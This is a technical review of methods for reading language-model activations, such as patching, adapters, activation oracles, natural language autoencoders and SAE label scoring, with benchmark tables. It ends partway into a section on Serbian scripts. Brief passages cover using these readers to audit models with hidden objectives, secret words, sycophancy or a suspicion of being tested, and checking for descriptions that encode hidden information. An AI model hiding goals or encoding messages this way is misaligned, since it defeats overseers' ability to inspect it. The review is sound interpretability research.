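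Vocabulary lenses need no second model. The logit lens ranks tokens by $Ux$, where $U$ is the unembedding matrix and $x$ is the activation, leaving aside a normalisation step. The tuned lens ranks them by $U(Ax + a)$, where researchers fit the matrix $A$ and offset $a$ for each layer. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses average derivatives instead of a fitted correction.

All three take dot products with a fixed direction for each token, so the earlier interference calculation roughly shows how they rank weak features. Suppose 50 concepts are active at strength 1, one more is active at 0.4, and the directions for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens are random. In a model with 2,000 dimensions, about 850 unrelated tokens would score higher than the weak concept by chance. With 8,000 dimensions, almost none would, and the weak concept would rank just behind the 50 strong ones. The lens would look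 much better on the wider model, but someone reading only the top ten tokens would miss the concept in both. Real token directions aren't random, so these figures are only illustrative.

### Patching an activation into a prompt

Patching feeds an activation back into a language model as if it were a word. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, describe the usual procedure:

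1. Run the subject model on a text and record the activation $x$ at one layer and token.
2. Write a second prompt that asks for the meaning of a placeholder.
3. Replace the placeholder's vector with $f(x)$, some transformation of the activation.
4. Let the model write its answer.

The simplest version, SelfIE, uses $f(x) = \alpha x$. Choosing $\alpha$ is difficult because the right value differs between activations and the workable range is often narrow. Outside that range, the model still writes fluent descriptions, but they have nothing to do with the activation.

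In one example, an SAE latent responded to code for handling events such as mouse clicks. Patching at three scales produced descriptions of a small hill, an alarm and a formal meeting. When a language model wrote texts to match these descriptions, 0%, 17% and 3% of the texts, respectively, activated the latent. Pepper and colleagues' trained method described the latent as "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", and 100% of the texts written to match that description activated the latent. They acknowledge that they picked a striking example.

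### Training only the input

Their method leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small adapter, which supplies the function $f$. The simplest effective version is

$$f(x) = \alpha x + b,$$

where $b$ is a learned vector, or bias. For Llama-3.1-8B this has only 4,097 parameters. The training data consists of vectors with known descriptions, either SAE directions with existing labels or vectors for 49,637 Wikipedia topics. To make a topic vector, the researchers record the activation for "Tell me about [topic]" and subtract the average over all topics. Training adjusts the adapter until the model assigns a high probability to the correct description.

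| Adapter trained on SAE labels | Parameters | Loss on held-out labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.83 |
| Scale only | 1 | 4.54 |
| Scale and bias | 4,097 | 1.79 |
| Scale, bias and a rank-64 matrix | 528,000 | 1.62 |
| Full matrix and bias | 16.8 million | 1.74 |

The bias $b$ accounts for about 85% of the best adapter's improvement in loss, but it is the same for every activation, so it carries no information about any particular one. When the researchers gave the adapter a vector of zeros, the model wrote generic descriptions in the style of the training labels. Much of the improvement therefore comes from learning what labels look like.

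A retrieval test gives better evidence that the model also uses the activation. The researchers compared each description with entries for the Wikipedia topics. The correct topic was the closest match for 79% of held-out topics with a scale-and-bias adapter, 94% with a full matrix, and about 1% with untrained patching.

The full matrix was less useful outside its training data. After training on Wikipedia topics, its descriptions of SAE latents activated the right latent 22% of the time, compared with 30% for untrained patching and 39% for the scale-and-bias adapter. An adapter with millions of parameters can partly memorise its training vectors, so a high score on one kind of vector may not carry over to another.

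Pepper and colleagues also tested adapters on SAE latents from two sizes of Llama:

| Generated texts that activate the latent | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained patching | 36.4% | 48.1% |
| Existing labels | 50.8% | 50.0% |
| Scale-and-bias adapter | 59.2% | 66.8% |

The adapter scores 7.6 points higher on the 70B model than on the 8B model, but untrained patching gains 11.7 points, so training the adapter adds less at 70B. The adapter's lead over the existing labels, however, grows from about 8 points to 17. The baseline therefore determines whether the method appears to benefit from scale. The two SAEs also come from different layers and have different numbers of latents.

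### The Taboo baseline

Pepper and colleagues wanted to know whether larger models are better at interpreting their own activations or just better at most things. They trained full-matrix adapters on Wikipedia topic vectors for Qwen-2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. As a control, they gave each model a topic's name and asked it to describe the topic without using the name. They scored these descriptions with the same retrieval test, but this time counted a success if the correct topic was among the 100 closest. They call this control the "Taboo" baseline, but it is unrelated to the Taboo models that hide a secret word.

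The baseline levelled off at an intermediate size, while the adapters' scores kept rising up to 72B. The adapters scored below the baseline at every size, but the gap narrowed. Untrained patching never reached 2%.

The control rules out the possibility that the adapters improved only because larger models know more about the topics or describe them better. In that case, the Taboo scores should have risen by a similar amount.

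Comparing Qwen models of different sizes doesn't separate the effect of the subject model's size from that of the reader's, because the same model plays both roles. A larger Qwen might represent topics more clearly, decode them better, or be better at inferring a topic from fragments. For example, a model that detects only "French", "chemist" and "vaccine" can use general knowledge to guess Louis Pasteur. The Taboo baseline doesn't measure this inference, since the model already has the topic's name.

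The adapter also grows with the model. A full-matrix adapter has about 13 million weights for the 7B model and 67 million for the 72B model. Each adapter was also trained on vectors from the middle half of its model's layers, or 14 layers in the smallest model and about 40 in the largest.

The Taboo score is not an upper bound either, because the adapter is allowed to name the topic. The results provide little evidence about weak features, because each topic vector comes from a prompt about that topic, and subtracting the average removes much of what might otherwise mask the topic.

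### Training an activation oracle

An activation oracle changes the reader as well as its input. Karvonen and colleagues start with the subject model and fine-tune it with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the existing weights. The oracle's prompt contains a question and a placeholder for each activation. After the second layer, they change the vector $h$ at each placeholder to

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}.$$

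The added vector therefore always has the same length as the one already there. This lets an oracle handle activations of very different lengths, but it doesn't amplify a weak feature relative to the stronger features in $x$. A feature that makes up 5% of the activation's length still makes up 5% after rescaling.

The training data has three parts. In the first, the oracle answers questions about instructions that the subject model received, such as what tone to adopt. In the second, it answers yes-or-no questions adapted from seven classification datasets. In the third, which needs no labels, it receives activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples across the three parts. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 GPU-hours, on a newer type of GPU, for Llama-3.3-70B.

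Karvonen and colleagues also added the datasets one at a time and tested the oracle after each addition. The full mixture did best in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. Each comparison uses the same model, so the improvement must come from the training, though adding a dataset increases both the amount and the variety of data. They report that both help.

Simple descriptions may not require fine-tuning the whole reader. Pepper and colleagues trained small LoRA oracles with the same model and data as their adapters, and the two methods performed about equally well. The oracle scored 81.6% on Wikipedia topics, compared with 82.9% for the adapter, and 62.3% on SAE latents, compared with 59.2%. However, only the oracle can answer different questions about the same activation.

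### Training on reconstruction

An NLA learns by reconstruction instead. Its verbalizer $V$ turns an activation into a description $t$ of up to about 500 tokens, and its reconstructor $R$ turns the description back into a vector. With activations scaled to length 1, training minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - R(t) \rVert^2, \qquad t \sim V(x).$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure the result by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

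$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}.$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. Always predicting the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

At each training step, the verbalizer describes a batch of activations and the reconstructor turns the descriptions back into vectors. Reinforcement learning then makes the verbalizer more likely to produce descriptions with low reconstruction error, while a penalty limits how far it drifts from readable text. Ordinary regression trains the reconstructor to match the original activations.

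The verbalizer and reconstructor begin as copies of the subject model and produce nonsense without training, so they need a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads truncated passages and lists what a language model would probably use to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to produce these lists from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the lists. This typically gives a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3–0.4, and further training raises it to 0.6–0.8.

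Even at an FVE of 0.8, a description can omit a weak feature. In the running example, with 50 features at strength 1 and one at 0.4, the weak feature contributes about 0.16/50, or 0.3%, of the activation's squared length. An FVE of 0.8 leaves about 20% of the variance unexplained, more than 60 times as much, so omitting the weak feature barely worsens the reconstruction.

Reconstruction could also succeed if the descriptions carried information in a code that people can't understand. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points or translated them into French. These changes lowered FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor relied mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

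The descriptions still contain many false claims. The rate of false claims about the input text, as judged by Claude Haiku 4.5, stayed roughly constant as reconstruction improved. Deleting a true claim usually damaged reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Claims that recurred in descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. None of these checks can verify claims about the model's internal reasoning, because there is no text to compare them with.

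The Opus 4.6 NLA beat the two Haiku NLAs on four of five tests despite its lower FVE, but the measurements make this lead even harder to interpret. FVE scores aren't directly comparable across models, because each is relative to the variance of that model's own activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also expect that a language model given the full input text would score well on all five tests. An NLA could therefore score higher by recovering slightly more of the text, or by reasoning better from fragments of it, without finding anything that the text doesn't reveal.

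The compute needed for training makes a fair comparison harder. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning alone took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs (576 GPU-hours) and raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. This compute requirement is a practical reason to give each model a different training budget, as the researchers did for the three Claude NLAs.

### Readers and subjects of different sizes

One way to separate the reader's contribution from the subject's is to use a large reader on a small model. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept Llama-3.1-8B as the subject and trained several models to describe its SAE latents. They then tested these readers on held-out latents, and on full activations and differences between activations, neither of which the readers had trained on.

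For latents, a language model judged how closely each description matched a reference label. For the other two, another model used the description to predict the vector's activity on a text, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, multiplied by 100.

| Reader of Llama-3.1-8B | SAE latents | Full activations | Activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.0 | 50.6 | 34.0 |
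| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned projection | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Untrained patching in Llama-3.1-8B | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The 8B reader outperformed the 70B reader on all three measures. On full activations, even untrained patching in the 8B model did better than the 70B reader, though the patching scores are the best of five attempts at different scales.

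This is probably because the larger model's activations use different directions for the same concepts. Its activations are also wider, so Li and colleagues had to add a projection, a matrix that converts vectors from one model's space to the other's. They either started this matrix with random values or first trained it on ordinary text to convert an 8B activation into the 70B model's activation for the same token. This alignment training raised the 70B reader's score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8 and nearly closed the gap on SAE latents.

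The 8B reader's advantage seems to depend on how similar the reader's and subject's activations are, although Li and colleagues interpret it as evidence that a model has "privileged access" to its own internals. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model from the same family, did about as well as the subject itself, while Qwen3-8B did much worse despite being a similar size. The advantage was greatest when training data was scarce. With 0.8% of the data, the Llama reader reached 71% of its final judge score on SAE latents and the Qwen reader 35%.

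These results show that a bigger reader's extra knowledge and fluency can't make up for poor alignment, though a 70B reader might still outperform smaller ones with a better projection or more training. Using a separate reader lets researchers vary its size independently of the model being read, but they then have to account for information lost between the two models.

The same problem affects a more complete set of pairings. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 models to describe SAE latents from their directions alone. They added the direction at one layer of the reader and fine-tuned only the layers above it. They took their labels from Neuronpedia, a public site that stores automatic descriptions of latents, and used a language model to filter out poor ones. The score is the share of held-out latents for which a judge decides that the new description agrees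 with the Neuronpedia label.

They trained a reader for each model size, then used an adapter to let the 27-billion-parameter reader interpret latents from the smaller models:

| Subject model | Reader of the same size | 27B reader |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 17.6% | 18.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 37.6% | 32.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 51.0% | 52.3% |

The readers in the middle column were trained on 24,000 labelled latents and the one in the right column on 48,000, which explains the two figures in the bottom row.

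Agreement rises from 17.6% to 51.0% when the subject model and the reader both grow. Pairing the 1B subject with a 27B reader raises agreement by only 0.6 points, a difference that chance could easily produce in a test of 1,000 latents. The larger reader does worse on the 4B subject. This suggests that much of the increase with size comes from the subject model, its SAE or the quality of its labels.

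The main reason for doubt is the adapter, which learns to convert whole activations and may lose some of what distinguishes individual latents. A more capable reader could be making up for that loss in the 1B model but not in the 4B model. Meng and colleagues also caution that each SAE has a different mix of features, and they ran each configuration only once.

The layer can matter as much as model size. With 12,000 training labels, the 27B model scored 48.1% at layer 16 but 24.5% at layer 53, which is below the 4B model's 32.9% at layer 9. The score at layer 53 may be lower because a direction injected late has fewer layers left to turn it into words, but the SAE at that layer is also different.

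In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the reader and subject the same size but trained the reader on how well its descriptions worked. They first trained it on Neuronpedia labels, then had it propose several descriptions for each new latent. Another language model wrote texts to match each description, and they measured how strongly those texts activated the latent. They then trained the reader to prefer descriptions whose texts produced high activations over plausible descriptions whose texts didn't, and repeated the process.

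The table shows how often texts written from a description activated the latent, at two layers of each Gemma 2 model:

| | 9B, layer one | 9B, layer two | 27B, layer one | 27B, layer two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEExplainer | 46.1% | 54.5% | 53.6% | 26.6% |
| Best Neuronpedia label | 40.0% | 49.4% | 44.4% | 18.8% |
| Lead in points | 6.1 | 5.1 | 9.3 | 7.8 |

The raw scores show no clear effect of size, because scores at the two layers tested in the 27B model differ by 27 points. Every method did badly at the second of these layers, so the layer or its SAE is a more likely cause than the reader. SAEExplainer's lead over the best existing label is larger on the 27B model than on the smaller Gemma, so a bigger reader may benefit more from this training, but the 27B SAEs also had eight times as many latents. On Llama-3.1-8B, almost the same size as the smaller Gemma, the lead was only 2.7 points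 at both layers.

The evaluation favours SAEExplainer because it was trained with a very similar reward. That reward is based on the highest activation across the generated texts, so it trains the model to describe what activates a latent strongly, without testing whether the same description holds when the latent is only weakly active.

### Reconstructing the text

In text inversion, a reader model reconstructs the passage from the activations and answers from the reconstructed text. This is especially worrying when comparing model sizes, because a larger reader may be better at both reconstructing the passage and answering from it.

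Pepper and colleagues tested hidden reasoning with prompts such as "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", which the model completes with "Athens" without mentioning Plato. The adapter named the unmentioned person or thing for 455 of 500 prompts, compared with 282 for untrained patching. But the researchers generated ten descriptions at every layer and token, and counted a prompt as a success if any of them contained the name. Among the prompts where both methods succeeded, only 4.3% of the adapter's descriptions contained the name.

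The reader is the same language model as the subject. If it recovered only "author of *The Republic*" from the activation, it could supply "Plato" from its own knowledge. Linear probes that convert activations into text embeddings found the missing answer in 85.6% of prompts, so the adapter's success probably doesn't depend entirely on such reasoning. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a book and its author tend to have similar embeddings.

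The risk with weak features is that a reader model infers them from stronger ones. For example, if conversations about safety tests usually mention a simulated company, the reader might detect the company and report that the subject model suspects a test, whether or not the subject model represents that suspicion. Linear probes can make the same mistake, but a language model has already learned many such associations before it is trained on any labelled activations.

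Some of the training encourages text inversion. Activation oracles practise predicting nearby tokens, and the NLA warm start uses descriptions that another model wrote from the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned NLA verbalizers for Opus 4.6 to answer questions and compared them with models that had first learned only to reproduce the preceding tokens. The models that started with token reproduction were often competitive, and additional NLA training didn't consistently improve the verbalizers.

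One reply to the objection is that an NLA can't copy everything, because its descriptions are shorter than many of the passages used in training, though it sometimes quotes sentences from the input. Another is that an NLA receives no question that might suggest the answer. If someone asks an oracle whether the model thinks a user is Russian, the question prompts a guess. An NLA that mentions Russian without being asked provides better evidence that the model thinks so.

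A stronger reply is to test for information that is absent from both the text and the reader's weights. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles can sometimes recover a secret word from a fine-tuned model, although they were trained from the original model and not on the secret. This control requires a reader that was not trained from the model being studied. In an audit of a model with a hidden objective, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started the NLA from the audited model, so the NLA's weights may already have contained some of the relevant information.

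Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested descriptions by editing them. Partway through a rhyming poem, an NLA description suggested that Opus 4.6 was planning to end the next line with "rabbit". They replaced the description's references to rabbits with references to mice, passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. When they added the difference with enough strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the intervention worked only about half the time. This shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the model. It is weaker evidence that the verbalizer described the original plan correctly, because an edit towards "mouse" might work even if the original description were wrong.

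### Better oracles in 2026

*Building Better Activation Oracles* tries to make text inversion less useful by changing the training questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a model's written reasoning into two parts and writes a question about the second. The question should be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations. The oracle receives only activations from the first part.

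The researchers made three other changes. They trained the oracle to predict text written by the subject model rather than text from the web. They also supplied activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and doubled the strength of the injected vectors. Together, the four changes raised the score on their new test suite, AObench, from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The new questions produced the largest single gain, raising the score to 0.310.

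Since the subject model, reader size and amount of training stayed the same, this improvement is due to the method. The researchers still call the gain in capability marginal and emphasise that the new oracles give more specific answers. Doubling the injection strength also raised the score for avoiding hallucinations from 79% to 85%.

Their work shows how much a score can depend on the metric. On one test of whether a model was flattering a user, the original oracle had an accuracy of 50% but an AUROC of 0.83. It tended to answer "No" to everything, but its probability of answering "Yes" was higher when the behaviour was present. If another model family has a different default answer, comparing the families by accuracy could make a difference in calibration look like a difference in detection.

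The number of activations also affects performance. When asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with the last 50. More activations make the passage easier to reconstruct, but the oracle must also be getting some other benefit from them, because the same language model scored below 2.10 when it read the full text.

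Hallucinations remain common, but repeated sampling can help identify them. On a secret-word test, keeping only the cases where at least eight of ten sampled answers agreed raised precision from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of cases. If the weakest features also produce the least consistent answers, this filter would tend to discard them, but the test doesn't show whether they do.

### How weak a signal a reader can describe

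SAEVerbalizer provides direct evidence on weak signals, because Meng and colleagues control the strength of the direction they inject. At each token in a chosen part of the prompt, they compute

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\hat{v},$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the latent's direction, scaled to length 1, and $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the vectors already there. An $\alpha$ of 0.01 therefore adds a signal about 1% as long as those vectors. They trained and tested the 27B reader separately at each strength:

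| Injection strength $\alpha$ | Latents from the whole dictionary | Latents near the start of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18.9% | 44.5% |
| 0.10 | 50.6% | 78.5% |
| 0.20 | 52.3% | 80.5% |
| 0.60 | 53.6% | 81.0% |
| 1.00 | 52.7% | 80.5% |

Performance barely changes between strengths of 0.1 and 1, then falls sharply by 0.01. The reader was trained at each strength, so unfamiliar inputs alone don't explain the drop. Performance drops less for latents near the start of the dictionary. The SAEs are Matryoshka SAEs, whose early latents tend to be general, and broad concepts may be easier to recover from a faint signal or may be easier to guess.

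The weak feature in the running example falls between the two lowest settings. At strength 0.4, it makes up about 5.6% of the activation's length among 50 features at strength 1, and 2.8% among 200. Testing several values between 0.01 and 0.1 would show where performance starts to fail. Repeating the test with the 1B and 4B readers would show whether larger readers can handle fainter signals.

Reading a real activation is probably harder, because the other active features in ordinary text change from token to token. This experiment adds the direction to a fixed prompt, so the reader can learn what the background looks like. It therefore tests whether the reader can detect a direction of small magnitude when other features mask it very little.

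Meng and colleagues came closer to testing masking when they injected two directions at once. Combining a latent for exhaustion with one for deadlines produced the description "deadlines and exhaustion". But they gave both directions equal strength and reported only selected examples. Gradually weakening one direction would show when the stronger concept displaces the weaker one from the description.

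## How the explainer, the judge and the text corpus change a score

Most labels for SAE latents come from an ordinary language model, called the explainer, that reads example passages. The explainer never receives an activation vector, so researchers can use the same one for every subject model, which is hard to do with an activation reader. The scores still depend on the explainer, the judge that tests its labels, and the text that both models read.

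### Scoring a label on ten passages

Automated interpretability has four steps:

1. Run the subject model and its SAE over a corpus, and record where each latent activates and how strongly.
2. Show the explainer some of the passages that activate one latent, with the activating tokens marked, and ask for a short label.
3. Give the judge the label and a mixture of new passages, and ask which of them activate the latent.
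4. Compare the judge's answers with the latent's real activations.

In a 2024 blog post, EleutherAI uses the example of a latent that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose it activates strongly after "don't" and weakly after "won't". The table gives the judge's answers for a narrow label and a broad one (the passages and numbers are invented):

| Passage | Real activation | Label: "stop" after "don't" | Label: the word "stop" |
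|---|---|---|---|
| Please don't stop now | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| They don't stop talking | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| I don't stop for lunch | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| The rain won't stop | 3 | No | Yes |
| She won't stop asking | 2 | No | Yes |
| The tap won't stop dripping | 2 | No | Yes |
| We missed the bus stop | 0 | No | Yes |
| Stop at the red light | 0 | No | Yes |
| The cake needs two eggs | 0 | No | No |
| Prices rose in March | 0 | No | No |

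With the narrow label, all three of the judge's positive answers are right, so precision is 100%. Recall is 50% overall, with 100% on the strong activations and 0% on the weak ones. With the broad label, recall is 100% and precision is 75%.

Changing the test passages can make either label look perfect or nearly perfect. If the evaluator tests only the passages that activate the latent most strongly, the narrow label makes no mistakes. If the evaluator draws the passages where the latent is inactive at random from a large corpus, hardly any will contain "stop", so the broad label makes almost no mistakes.

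"Weak" here means weak relative to the latent's other activations, not relative to everything else in the activation. A bad label isn't always the cause of poor recall on weak activations. EleutherAI found that a latent's weak activations tend to be less related to the feature it mainly detects, especially in smaller dictionaries, so some of them may be interference.

### OpenAI's neuron study and what came after

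*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) first applied the procedure to neurons, using GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2. In the scoring method, known as simulation, the judge predicted a neuron's activation at every token, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2024), AI Singapore's repost of an OpenAI announcement, describes experiments that varied the size of the explainer, the judge and the subject model. The average score rose with the explainer's capability, but GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than people did, and the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Scores also improved when OpenAI trained subject models with different activation functions, so a gap in scores between two model families can come from their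 architecture.

Score trends across subject model sizes are harder to interpret, because a lower score can mean either that the model's units are less coherent or that they need more complicated descriptions than the explainer can write. EleutherAI's labels for SAE latents from Llama-3 8B scored lower than its labels for latents from the much smaller GPT-2. EleutherAI suggested that the Llama labels might need to be more complex, or that the Llama SAEs had too few latents for the model's width.

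*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) retested the GPT-4 explanations. It checked whether each neuron activated on all and only the texts its explanation covered, and whether intervening on the neuron had the effect the explanation implied. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

Later work mostly moved from neurons to SAE latents, which get much higher scores than neurons do. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) also found that the benefit of a better explainer levels off. Larger explainers still beat small ones, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels scored about as well as Llama 3.1 70B's, and both scored about as well as a person's. The prompts had been tuned for Llama, which may have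 lowered Claude's scores. Using a smaller judge lowered scores even on these relatively easy tests.

### Detection, fuzzing and intervention

Paulo and colleagues introduced most of the scoring methods now in use. They argue that predicting whether a latent activates matters more than predicting how strongly, because a latent is inactive on almost all text.

The judge assesses whole passages in detection and marked tokens in fuzzing, so a label that identifies the right tokens but omits their context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. With Llama 70B as the judge, scoring 100,000 latents costs about $600–700 by either method, compared with $18,700 for token-by-token simulation. Across 81 labels, fuzzing scores had the highest correlation with human ratings, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

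The lower cost lets researchers test weak activations as well as strong ones. Paulo and colleagues sorted each latent's activations by strength into ten equal groups (deciles) and tested labels on ten passages from each. Labels written from only the most strongly activating passages were concise and good at rejecting passages that didn't activate the latent, but their accuracy fell sharply in the lower deciles. Labels written from a random sample of activating passages lost less accuracy there, though some were too vague to be useful. Testing on only the strongest activations, as many evaluations do, would hide this difference.

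Intervention scoring tests what a latent does to the model's output. The researchers amplify the latent while the subject model writes, then measure how much more probable the label becomes, according to the judge, given the altered text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(\text{label} \mid \text{altered text}) - \log p(\text{label} \mid \text{normal text})\right]$$

A strong enough intervention makes almost any latent's effect obvious, so latents are compared only at the same intervention strength, defined by how much the intervention changes the model's next-token probabilities. One latent in Gemma 2 9B made the model write words related to reputation, although no simple description covered the texts that activated it. On average, latents with lower fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores. Discarding latents with poor detection or fuzzing scores may therefore remove some that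 have a clear effect on the output.

### Scoring latents without labels

A low score can come from a bad latent or a bad label. Paulo and Belrose (2026) remove the label in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. In their main test, intruder detection, the judge sees four passages that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The four activating passages all come from the same decile of activation strength, so the test can measure weak and strong activations separately.

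The researchers did the task themselves for 105 latents from SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. Their accuracy averaged 64% overall and 78% on the strongest activations. Language models also did worse on weaker activations, by up to 20 points, but stayed well above chance. For the most interpretable latents, accuracy was above 75% even in the lowest deciles. Weak activations can carry information about a latent, which is a good reason to include them in a test.

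In a variation, all five passages activated the latent, but one came from a different activation decile. When four were from the top decile and one was from the bottom, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one 51% of the time. If most latents had a single meaning that was either present or absent, strong and weak passages would look alike and accuracy would be near the 20% expected by chance. Even a carefully written label that fits a latent's strong activations may therefore be wrong for its weak ones.

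Even without an explainer, the score still depends on the judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with human scores, while Llama 3.1 8B got only 27% of the answers right and its scores had a correlation of 0.52. A version that needs less compute replaces the judge with a small embedding model, which turns each passage into a vector and checks whether the activating passages cluster together. After fine-tuning, it agreed with people about as well as a large judge did, but without fine-tuning the correlation was only 0.42.

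### How much of a score comes from the pipeline

The most thorough test of these choices appeared in July 2026. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored latents from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model, and changed one part of the procedure at a time:

- the corpus (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or GitHub code)
- the random draw of ten passages from the 100 that activate the latent most strongly (five draws)
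- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording of the label (three paraphrases)
- the SAE design (BatchTopK, Matryoshka or ReLU)

Gemini Flash was always the judge. Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, the researchers used purity, which measures whether the passages that activate a latent most strongly are the ones that express the labelled concept. The table gives each factor's share of the variance:

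| Model and metric | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, simulation | 38% | 50% | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Pythia, detection | 60% | 20% | 11% | 8% | 1% |
| Pythia, fuzzing | 48% | 11% | 11% | 29% | 0% |
| Pythia, purity | 24% | 63% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Apertus, simulation | 39% | 47% | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Apertus, detection | 46% | 17% | 9% | 13% | 15% |
| Apertus, fuzzing | 29% | 8% | 6% | 57% | 0% |
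| Apertus, purity | 23% | 62% | 9% | 5% | 1% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix, and the main text gives different values for some of them. For example, the share for the draw in simulation on Pythia is 50% in the appendix and 59% in the main text. In both versions, the four pipeline choices together have a larger effect than the SAE design on every metric.

Comparing four factors with one favors the four. For detection on Apertus, the design mattered more than either the explainer or the wording. The shares in each row add up to about 100%, so they leave out real differences between latents. Some of the corpus effect may also be real, since a latent for Python code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections of text.

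The effect of the draw is harder to justify, because the latent stays the same. For one Pythia latent, the explainer wrote nearly identical labels from all five draws, yet the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score stayed at 0.65.

Averaging across latents didn't always remove this variation. The mean simulation score across the Pythia latents was 0.52 for one draw and −0.12 for another, while mean detection scores stayed between 0.61 and 0.63. With about 240 latents, independent errors should move the mean simulation score by only about 0.02, so something that affected the whole draw must have changed, perhaps the evaluation passages. The published simulation prompt also specifies one number per text, although the paper describes token-by-token predictions, so the simulation results may not apply to OpenAI's original method.

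Detection still ranked individual latents poorly when the draw changed. The researchers measured this with the intraclass correlation, the share of variance that comes from stable differences between latents, where 1 is perfect and below 0.5 is poor. It was 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus when the draw changed, compared with 0.75 and 0.85 when the explainer changed. The correlation across draws was low partly because detection scores differed little from one latent to another. A researcher who picks the ten best latents from one draw can't expect them to rank highest in the next.

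Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that fuzzing is unreliable under every change. That seems too strong in general, because fuzzing agreed well with people in the study by Paulo and colleagues. Fuzzing's mean score on Pythia was only 0.53–0.57 in the 2026 tests, barely above chance, so this version of fuzzing may have measured very little even before the changes.

### Activation thresholds and missing latents

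Van der Ben and colleagues scored only active latents, which they defined as those whose highest activation anywhere in the corpus exceeded 0.1 for Pythia or 100 for Apertus. The thresholds differ a thousandfold because activations are typically in single digits for Pythia's latents and in the hundreds or thousands for Apertus's.

The two thresholds may not be equally strict. Suppose a typical latent peaks at 5 in Pythia and at 1,000 in Apertus. A latent that peaks at 5% of its model's typical level would reach 0.25 in Pythia and pass, but in Apertus it would reach 50 and be excluded.

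To get about 250 active latents per model, the researchers sampled 300 candidates from Pythia and 2,000 from Apertus. In the corpus experiment, 258 Pythia candidates (86%) and 264 Apertus candidates (about 13%) qualified on at least one corpus. The Apertus scores therefore cover about an eighth of its latents, probably the ones that are easiest to activate.

The researchers say the Apertus figure is low because each latent rarely activates. But each corpus had 320,000 tokens, and with 160 of 65,536 latents active per token, the average latent would activate about 780 times. Either a minority of latents account for most of the activity, or the threshold excludes many latents that activate only faintly, and the counts alone don't show which.

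Requiring ten activating passages instead of one further reduced the Pythia set from 258 latents to 143 and the Apertus set from 264 to 130.

The corpus similarly affects rare latents. Paulo and colleagues ran a Gemma 2 9B SAE with 131,000 latents over 10 million tokens of web text, and 15% of the latents never activated. On the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never activated. In an SAE with 16,000 latents on the same model, far fewer latents had too few examples. A fixed corpus can therefore miss more of a larger SAE's latents, starting with the rarest.

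### Labels in other languages and scripts

A label can be accurate on the corpus it came from and still be too broad. Karne (June 2026) tested this in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* with Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Converting text from one script to the other changes only the characters.

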